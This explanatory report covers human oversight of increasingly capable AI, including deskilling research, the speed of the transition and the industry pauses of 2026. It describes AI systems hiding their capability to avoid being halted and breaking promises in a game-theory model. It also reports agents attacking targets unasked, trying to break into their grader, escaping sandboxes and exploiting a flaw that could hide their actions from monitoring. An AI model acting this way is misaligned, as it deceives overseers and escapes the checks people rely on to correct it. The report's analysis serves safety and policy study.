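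AI safety researchers have studied several ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. They can split a large task into pieces that the judge can follow, have an AI critic point out possible flaws, or have two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Another method is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements and see whether it does better than the supervisor. Since nobody has a vastly superhuman research system to test these methods on, experimenters usually create the gap between judge and system artificially, for example by hiding a document from the judge or using a small AI model in place of a person.

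Such methods often help, though not reliably across tasks. They seem to help most when the judge lacks information that the stronger system can point to, such as the relevant passage in a document. They are less dependable when the judge lacks the skill to evaluate the argument. An AI that makes honest mistakes may also be much easier to supervise than one that has worked out which mistakes the judge will miss. The research is promising, but people still have reason to worry about their own skills.

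The people best placed to check AI are also starting to rely on it. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Part of the rise may come from mathematicians acknowledging their use of AI more honestly. Whether using AI makes someone a worse mathematician depends largely on what they stop doing themselves.

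### How delegation could erode skill

A reviewer might let an AI check the statistics in the applications she reviews because it is faster. She then practises less, so her own statistical skills decline. The AI looks even better by comparison, so she gives it more to do. Her colleagues see how many applications she gets through and copy her, and this reliance can keep growing even if the AI never improves.

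People's loss of skill can also affect the AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine radiologists who train on an AI's annotations and gradually lose the ability to catch errors the AI misses. They confirm its suggestions, and the AI learns from those confirmations. It would then become more confident in its mistakes, because doctors would appear to have independently agreed with them.

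Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn the loop into a mathematical model. Human capability without AI, H, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means full competence. D is the share of work that people delegate. K is AI capability, which stays fixed during each simulation. In a population where everyone delegates equally, the two quantities change at the rates

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

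change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first part of the top equation represents learning. People learn from the work they still do, at a rate set by α, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second part represents forgetting, at a rate set by β. In the bottom equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, with sensitivity γ, and when other people delegate, with sensitivity δ.

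The simulations set α at 0.05, β at 0.03 and ε at 0.01. With those values, a person with a capability of 0.8 starts to get worse once she delegates more than about a quarter of her work. If γ and δ are both 0.5, K is 0.9 and she delegates 10 per cent of her work, the share she delegates rises to about 10.9 per cent in the next step. Half of the rise comes from the AI's advantage and half from her copying other people.

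Park and colleagues ran this for 100 simulated people over 200 steps, adding some random variation and occasional AI failures. When AI capability was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell steeply as AI improved further:

| AI capability | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

A slightly better AI makes people far less capable on their own, because their practice falls below the amount they need to keep their skills. This has been called the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which more food for the prey destabilises the populations of both predator and prey.

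They also simulated making people work without AI some of the time. With AI capability at 0.90, reserving a fifth of the work for people raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and reserving two-fifths raised it to 0.528. AI failures had a similar effect because they forced people to practise. Spending the time AI saved on a different skill also helped, but only until AI became good at that skill too.

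### Why the model's numbers are not forecasts

Park and colleagues chose many of the model's values without measuring them, including the learning rate, the sensitivity to other people's choices and the 5 per cent rate of AI failures. They also assumed that AI can do 70 per cent of professional cognitive tasks, but this "scope" doesn't appear in the equations they print.

The forgetting rates estimated from earlier studies ranged from about 5 per cent per session for school pupils to 0.2 per cent a month for airline pilots. But each estimate comes from one observed decline, which isn't enough to test whether the loss follows the model's curve. The estimates also use a fixed learning rate of 1.0, whereas the simulations use 0.05. A step has no definite length, so 200 steps could mean about four years if each is a week, or nearly 17 if each is a month.

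The threshold also depends on how skilled people are at the start and how much they delegate. In the equations without random variation, people who start with enough skill and delegate little enough remain fully capable at any AI capability below 1. The simulations start everyone at a skill level of around 0.8, with about a tenth of their work delegated. People who start with more skill or delegate less might remain capable with a better AI.

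The paper also compares the threshold with real AI systems by dividing their scores on professional exams and other tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and later models reached 0.94 to 0.96. These ratios would mean that AI passed the danger point years ago only if they corresponded to values of K in the model. Nobody has shown that they do, and passing a medical exam is very different from doing a doctor's job.

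The claim that skill loss is practically irreversible also looks too strong. The paper estimates that people with no capability would need about 2,000 steps without AI to get back to a capability of 0.5. Solving the learning equation with the same values gives about 92 steps, because people learn faster as their skill returns. Those 92 steps could still take years, and people may not want to give up AI for that long.

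The best evidence for the model is its close fit to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption used to represent delegation. But scores may have fallen for many reasons unrelated to the spread of internet access, and the fit doesn't test the model's prediction of a sudden collapse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis. The model is most useful for showing how ordinary assumptions about practice and forgetting could produce an abrupt loss of skill.

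### Why too few people may stay independent

People might protect themselves by keeping some skills that don't depend on AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao ask how much of this independence competition would favour. They assume that staying independent reduces a person's growth by a fraction c in normal times, because using AI is more productive. With probability p in each human generation, the AI fails, and only independent people leave descendants.

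If a fraction f of a family stays independent, its long-run growth rate is

p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

This is highest when f = p/c, or when f = 1 if p is greater than c. If independence carries a 30 per cent penalty, competition favours 40 per cent independence when the chance of failure is 12 per cent, but only 10 per cent when it is 3 per cent. So as AI becomes more reliable, fewer people keep the skills to manage without it.

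Competition could leave too few independent people to control AI. In the model, the penalty people can impose on AI systems that don't serve them is proportional to the share of people who are independent. Suppose serving people reduces an AI system's growth by 20 per cent, and a fully independent population could impose a 50 per cent penalty. At least 40 per cent of people must then be independent to remove the advantage of selfish behaviour, even if they never misjudge an AI system. When the chance of failure is 3 per cent, competition leaves only a quarter of that share independent.

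People who stay able to work without AI bear the burden themselves but share the benefit with everyone, as do people who check which AI systems are helpful. A hospital that trains its doctors to work without AI may charge more than its rivals, and those rivals can still count on its doctors to notice if the AI starts making dangerous mistakes. Each hospital therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

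Here too, companies and agencies could change much faster than a population changes through births and deaths. But an AI failure would rarely destroy everyone who relied on AI, and institutions can correct the problem by making everyone share the burden. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying during the easier parts of a flight. An airline that followed this recommendation would lose less to its competitors if they all had to follow it too.

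### Experiments on deskilling and learning

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

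| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, in the three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors detected adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced. In the later months, doctors found adenomas more often with AI than without it, but in both cases less often than before it was introduced. Someone who looked only at those months would conclude that AI helped and miss the decline.

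AI may not have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, 74 per cent more than in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients in the two periods may also have differed. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be a little surprising if they lost so much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a habit they might lose quickly.

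A comparison group would help rule out such explanations. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that testing people after taking away their AI shows what they can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. To learn that, researchers must follow similar people who worked without AI over the same period.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version and some with only their usual books and notes. All then took an exam on the same material without AI.

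Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the comparison group during practice, but 17 per cent worse on the exam. Many had asked for the answers, and they didn't realise afterwards that they had learned less. The tutoring version gave hints and used teachers' notes on common mistakes. Its users did 127 per cent better than the comparison group in practice, but only about as well on the exam.

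Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar with adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The largest difference was in finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to supervise an AI programmer. The engineers with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been due to chance.

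Engineers who used AI to explain ideas tended to do much better on the quiz than those who had it write everything. This fits the results from the Turkish school. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The quiz also came too soon to show how much either group would remember a month later.

These experiments measure different kinds of harm. The Polish doctors may have lost a skill they already had, whereas the pupils and programmers failed to gain a new one. Park and colleagues use the pupils' results to estimate how fast people forget, but those pupils may have forgotten nothing. For a regulator, a failure to learn could do more damage than forgetting in the long run, because experienced reviewers may keep their judgement for years, but an agency that never trains new reviewers will eventually have none.

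### Learning from superhuman Go and chess programs

AI can also make people better at working without it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and strong programs soon became available to other professionals. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

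Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI appeared. They also played new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier new moves. The players may have memorised some of them from AI programs, and there was no group of professionals without access to AI to compare them with. Still, tournament players had to choose their moves unaided, so AI overtaking people at Go seems to have made people better at the game.

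Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people an AI's ideas directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that affected its choices. They kept the patterns that another AI could learn from examples and that seemed unusual in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried to solve new positions.

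All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its examples. This is encouraging, since people at that level have little left to learn from human teachers. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practising that kind of puzzle. The researchers had also discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another AI. They showed that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but it is unclear how much of AlphaZero's ability those ideas account for.

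### Why some people improved

The clearest difference between these cases is who did the thinking.

| People | What the AI did | Unaided performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with an ordinary chatbot | Often supplied the answer | Worse than without AI |
| Pupils with a tutor | Gave hints | About the same |
| Programmers | Explained the code or wrote it | Worse on average |
| Endoscopists | Pointed out possible growths as they worked | Worse than before |
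| Go professionals | Helped them study between games | Better |
| Chess grandmasters | Showed its moves after they had tried | Better |

Go and chess players chose a move before seeing the AI's, so they could learn something specific from each disagreement. The pupil who asked for an answer without first trying the problem herself never found out what she would have got wrong.

Competition also gave players a strong reason to improve. Tournaments ban AI assistance, so professionals who stop practising lose games and income. A reviewer who relies on AI, by contrast, may process more applications and earn a promotion. The players were also unusually dedicated, and a method that works for a top grandmaster might do little for an overworked official.

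The players could also trust the chess program they learned from, which matters just as much. A superhuman program gives much better advice than any person, and someone who doubts the advice can test it by playing out the game. But a drug reviewer who learned from the AI she was supposed to supervise might pick up its blind spots along with its knowledge. It would be better to learn from real outcomes, but they arrive slowly, and many decisions never produce a clear one.

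People can also improve without becoming able to supervise AI. Go professionals are still far weaker than the best programs, and often have to accept that a move is good without knowing why. But weaker players can still be useful critics. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman Go program in 14 of 15 games. Researchers had trained another AI to search for the program's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned to exploit one himself. The program failed to detect that he was surrounding a large group of its stones, which most human players would have noticed.

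Heydari suggests that people who delegate a task could lose practice in doing it while getting better at supervising it. None of the three deskilling studies directly measured skill at supervising. That skill might be enough to judge an AI's work on tasks where checking is much easier than producing. It seems less likely to be enough for a drug trial, where a good critic needs to know how real trials go wrong.

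A regulator could borrow some of the conditions that helped the players. It could have reviewers record their own judgement of an application before they see the AI's, then discuss the differences. It could also test them on old applications with known outcomes, so that they didn't depend on the AI to mark their answers. Both practices take time away from new applications, and the regulator would have to keep setting aside time for them even in years when the AI seemed to make no mistakes.

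## How the speed of the transition affects human decisions

Practising without AI, testing reviewers on old cases and changing course after a mistake all take time. The speed of the transition might affect human influence even if people were as capable as they needed to be. For example, a drug regulator whose reviewers understand every application could still lose control of the results if new kinds of drug arrived faster than it could learn how the last ones had turned out.

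### Counting the chances to correct a mistake

To correct a mistake, people have to notice it, decide what to do, do it and see whether it worked. The number of times they can go through this before a choice becomes hard to reverse is roughly

corrections = time until the choice is hard to reverse / time per correction

Some choices can't be corrected later. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't take them back.

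The European Union's AI Act shows how long one correction can take. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, so legislators had to add some. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the developers of these models began a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties from August 2026, 63 months after the proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. Over a period of the same 44-month length, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, METR's estimate of the length of task AI can do rose about 600-fold.

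The table compares this with the drug regulator's eighteen months and with two pauses at AI companies in 2026. In the table, the length of the transition means the time until choices become hard to reverse.

| Response | Time per correction | Two-year transition | Five-year transition | Twenty-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law like the AI Act | 63 months | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| The drug regulator's retraining | 18 months | 1.3 | 3.3 | 13 |
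| A six-week pause | 6 weeks | 17 | 43 | 174 |
| An 11-day pause | 11 days | 66 | 166 | 664 |

The laboratories' figures understate how long a full response takes, because a company can repair its systems in eleven days and still need months to find out whether the repairs worked. The AI Act's figure may overstate how long authorities need, since they can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT four months after its release, and OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service about four weeks later. Stock exchanges respond faster still, because they decide what to do in advance. In March 2020, automatic rules stopped trading on American exchanges for 15 minutes on four days, which gave traders time to think.

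In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison is slightly unfair because the slowness of legislatures also gives people time to object.

More attempts to correct a problem help only if each one has a reasonable chance of working, which depends on how capable people are. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of fixing the problem, the chance that the problem remains after N attempts is (1 − p)^N.

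| Chance that one attempt works | Problem survives 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | almost never |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 44% |

People who understand a system well get most of the benefit from the first few attempts. People who barely understand it still fail nearly half the time after sixteen attempts. They would probably do worse in practice, because someone who misses a fault once will tend to miss it again for the same reason. Slowing the transition therefore can't fully make up for a large capability gap, and skill can't help people who get no second attempt.

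### Slow and fast takeoff

Arguments about pace often concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave time to pass laws, try them and replace them. In a fast one, people might have no chance to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on what they had prepared beforehand.

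Bostrom wrote the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to make. If the AI does most of the work, the effort grows as the AI improves. The AI's ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to that ability. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

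The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because many people would be trying to build powerful AI, and they would probably first build a slightly worse version that would already be changing the world. The main objection is that some abilities may appear suddenly once a system passes a threshold, much as humans took over the planet with brains not hugely different from those of chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI developers deliberately pursue useful abilities and would notice an easy improvement early.

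If he is right, people get practice on systems nearly as powerful as the dangerous ones, which raises the chance that each correction works. But "slow" here means only slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff. World output would grow at about 19 per cent a year during the four-year doubling, and four years is less than the time between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement.

The evidence from 2026 looks more like the gradual progress Christiano describes than an overnight jump, since each model has been followed by a somewhat better one. But this doesn't show how the later stages will go. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI.

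### Choices that people have to make early

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that if recent trends continue, the total research effort of AI systems would grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Progress would speed up most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and less in those that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

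They illustrate the effect on decisions by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. In this version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

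AI advisers could help leaders think faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some hard questions can wait until good advisers exist. But they argue that some problems will arrive before there is AI that people can trust to solve them, and that some solutions work only if people start early. Their examples include reforms to institutions that change slowly and agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives. They also want people to begin designing rules for the rights of digital beings and for claims on resources in space.

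An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of ending up with all the benefits of advanced AI. If both dislike risk, they will prefer a guaranteed half. Two years later, one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning and no longer wants to settle for half, even though neither country has become less reasonable.

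Deciding early also means deciding with less knowledge. A treaty written in 2027 about the rights of digital minds might rest on a theory of consciousness that looks foolish by 2030. This is a reason to settle early who gets to decide, and perhaps to share out the first claims, while leaving the details open to revision. Fixing the details permanently is harder to justify, even though they will be more difficult to negotiate later.

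### Promises from a party that is gaining power

Mohseni shows how a change in power can stop people and AI from reaching a deal that would benefit both. His model has two periods. After the first, people can halt the transition and keep the current division of resources. If they continue it, they bargain with the AI again in the second period, when it is more capable and depends on them less.

In an invented example, people and an AI each hold 0.5 units of resources. Continuing to develop the AI would triple the total to 3 units, but the stronger AI would then leave people only 10 per cent, or 0.3 units.

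| | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go on without a promise | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Go on with a binding promise of 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Without a promise, people halt the transition, because halting gives them 0.5 and continuing gives them only 0.3, and a large gain is lost. If the AI makes a binding promise to give people 20 per cent of the total, both sides do better than if people had halted. The same is true of any share between a sixth and five-sixths. A non-binding promise isn't enough, because once people have let the transition continue, the AI does better by breaking it and keeping 2.7.

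People can get a better promise from the AI early, while their threat to halt is still credible. If a halt would certainly work, they can refuse any offer below 16.7 per cent, which is worth 0.5. If they wait until a halt has only an even chance of working, refusing is worth 0.4 on average (0.5 if the halt works and 0.3 if it fails), so they would accept anything above 13.3 per cent. Once they can't halt at all, the AI doesn't need to offer more than 10 per cent.

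Enforcement also gets harder because, as Mohseni points out, a commitment device has to bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Sufficient alignment would make the device unnecessary, since people would continue if they expected the AI to treat them well anyway. But they would need good evidence of that alignment before giving up the option to halt.

People also have to know when to halt, which gives a capable AI a reason to look less capable than it is. In Mohseni's model, if people would stop any highly capable system, all such systems hide their ability when hiding lowers their payoff by a small enough amount. For example, if continuing adds 10 to the AI's payoff and evaluators have a 40 per cent chance of catching it, it hides its ability whenever hiding subtracts less than 6. Even an aligned AI may do this, because it also benefits from continuing. Mohseni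 therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

The same commitment problem applies to companies and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that situation and then stop. The promise may be sincere, but a company with more customers, more investors and a larger lead will have more to lose by keeping it.

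### Ways that slowing down can fail or do harm

People can still lose influence gradually when they have more time. If employers and governments need people slightly less each year, a slower transition may only spread the loss over more years, which can make it harder to notice. Voters who would react strongly to losing half their bargaining power in two years may adjust to losing it over twenty.

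A pause can also lead to a larger jump in capabilities afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If developers stopped their largest training runs for a year but kept buying chips and improving algorithms at those rates, the first run after the pause could have about 13.5 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. People would then face a much stronger model without having had the chance to learn from the ones in between. The jump would be smaller if the pause discouraged companies from buying chips, or if a rule limited all capabilities research rather than only the largest runs.

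Rivals might also catch up during a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for half a year could lose its lead, and its caution would then matter less. Partly for this reason, Amodei thinks stopping altogether is infeasible and undesirable. thezvi thinks America's effective lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, partly because catching up with the best models is different from pushing well past them.

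Delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. That is a small reduction if a year of safety work does much good, but a delay that achieves nothing would not produce it.

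The most important practical question about a slowdown is how people would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. He thinks researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from current models, and that one or two extra years of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

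This argument is good for technical research but less so for institutions. The EU could have used two more years after 2023 to finish its law, and governments could have trained staff before needing them. People who wait for the most informative models before slowing down may also have little time left.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that one or two years of slower development won't be nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China isn't that long, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume development as slowly as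 possible without losing.

### Whether slow adoption gives people enough time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much more relaxed view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI, using it in products, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the production process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. More of people's work would consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

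If this is right, the time that matters for the drug regulator is how long drug companies take to reorganise around AI, not the time between one model and the next. Reorganising could take a long time, so the regulator may get many chances to correct its procedures even if AI itself improves very fast.

AI adoption has been much faster in some of the places that most affect the pace of the transition. Over six months in 2026, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading about a quarter of it, and mathematicians' acknowledged use of AI also rose steeply. Neither trend shows that hospitals or ministries are changing as quickly, but AI research doesn't depend on their adoption. If AI companies adopt their own systems within months, slow adoption elsewhere does little to limit how capable AI becomes.

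The incidents of 2026 are a more direct challenge because they arose in research and testing, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented them. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Amodei says the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. In September, another OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

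Still, Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the economic damage at Hugging Face was small, and that OpenAI responded with roughly the measures they recommend. Amodei, who runs an AI company, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet, though his forecast may prove wrong. The incidents make it hard to rely on adoption to set the pace of the transition, but they don't show that people have lost control of AI in general.

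### What companies did with the pauses of 2026

OpenAI first slowed down in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Engineers from those projects worked on securing the company's systems, with help from AI models.

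In September, after the configuration error, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these flaws and mistakes let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

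Eleven days was evidently long enough to find and fix real problems. One was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, so the fix also protected people outside the company. It is less clear how many problems remained. In October, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier review had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

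Anthropic's pause is longer but narrower. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it acquires its basic abilities. He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

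*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay and make up some of the lost time.

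Lifland's group estimates that the six-week pause will delay dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. So the pause may give Anthropic six weeks to prepare for one training run, but give everyone else only two or three more days to prepare for more dangerous AI. Even those days may matter little if a rival continues pretraining as planned.

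Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its work is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including new models in September and November. But the commentator accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

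There is some evidence that these pauses increased what people could do through their institutions. OpenAI's staff learned how agents could escape and got better tools for detecting and stopping them, which directly increases the power to correct. Anthropic assigned more people to oversight, and many of them will probably get better at it. But the published figures count repairs and staff transfers, and don't measure whether researchers became better at judging an AI's work, with or without AI assistance. AI agents also did much of the searching at OpenAI, so the company could have become more secure while its engineers' unaided skill stayed the same.

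### Proposals for a speed limit

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. thezvi says that OpenAI then made the same commitment, but that neither has fully provided that access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

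The November essay adds a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A law would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes as experimental. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety work during those days.

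Lifland's group modelled both waiting periods on the assumption that they apply throughout takeoff. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. Even so, five months is little more than a quarter of the time the drug regulator needs to retrain its reviewers. A waiting period might help more by giving evaluators a fixed time to study each model before that model starts changing the next one. Fourteen days is probably too short for much of that study, but practising the procedure might make a longer wait easier to introduce.

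People also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei prefers to block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, since nobody yet knows how to judge reliably whether a powerful model is safe enough. Compliance with a cap is easier to measure, but the cap would also slow harmless research, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

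OpenAI's proposal bears most directly on the order of AI and human capability gains. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote that these limits could rise as confidence in safety grows "and as human capabilities grow", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If AI could advance only as far as people's abilities allowed, co-development would be a requirement, and companies that wanted better AI would have a reason to invest in improving those abilities.

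If regulators tied a limit on AI to human capability, the limit would depend on how they measured that capability. A reviewer might get better at catching errors with an AI checker but worse at catching them alone. Testing her with the checker would raise the limit, while testing her alone would lower it. The first measure would let AI raise its own limit by making its users look more capable, and the second would ignore real improvements in how people use tools. A sensible rule would probably test whether people can find faults that their AI tools miss. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

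For now, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor what a model is doing. Monitoring may get harder, because models increasingly reason without writing it out. To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, and lower scores are better. Developers can compute perplexity during training, so a model may have less opportunity to hide its ability than in an ordinary test. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

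The same article raises the question of who would enforce any of this. Amodei wants Congress to give a government agency the power to block dangerous models, but OpenAI hasn't said what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement between competitors to slow down might be illegal as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked legislators whether it would be. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the need for a slowdown, though he has a financial reason to do so because his company sells AI chips. Critics accuse Anthropic of self-interest too, saying it wants rules that would hold back its competitors.

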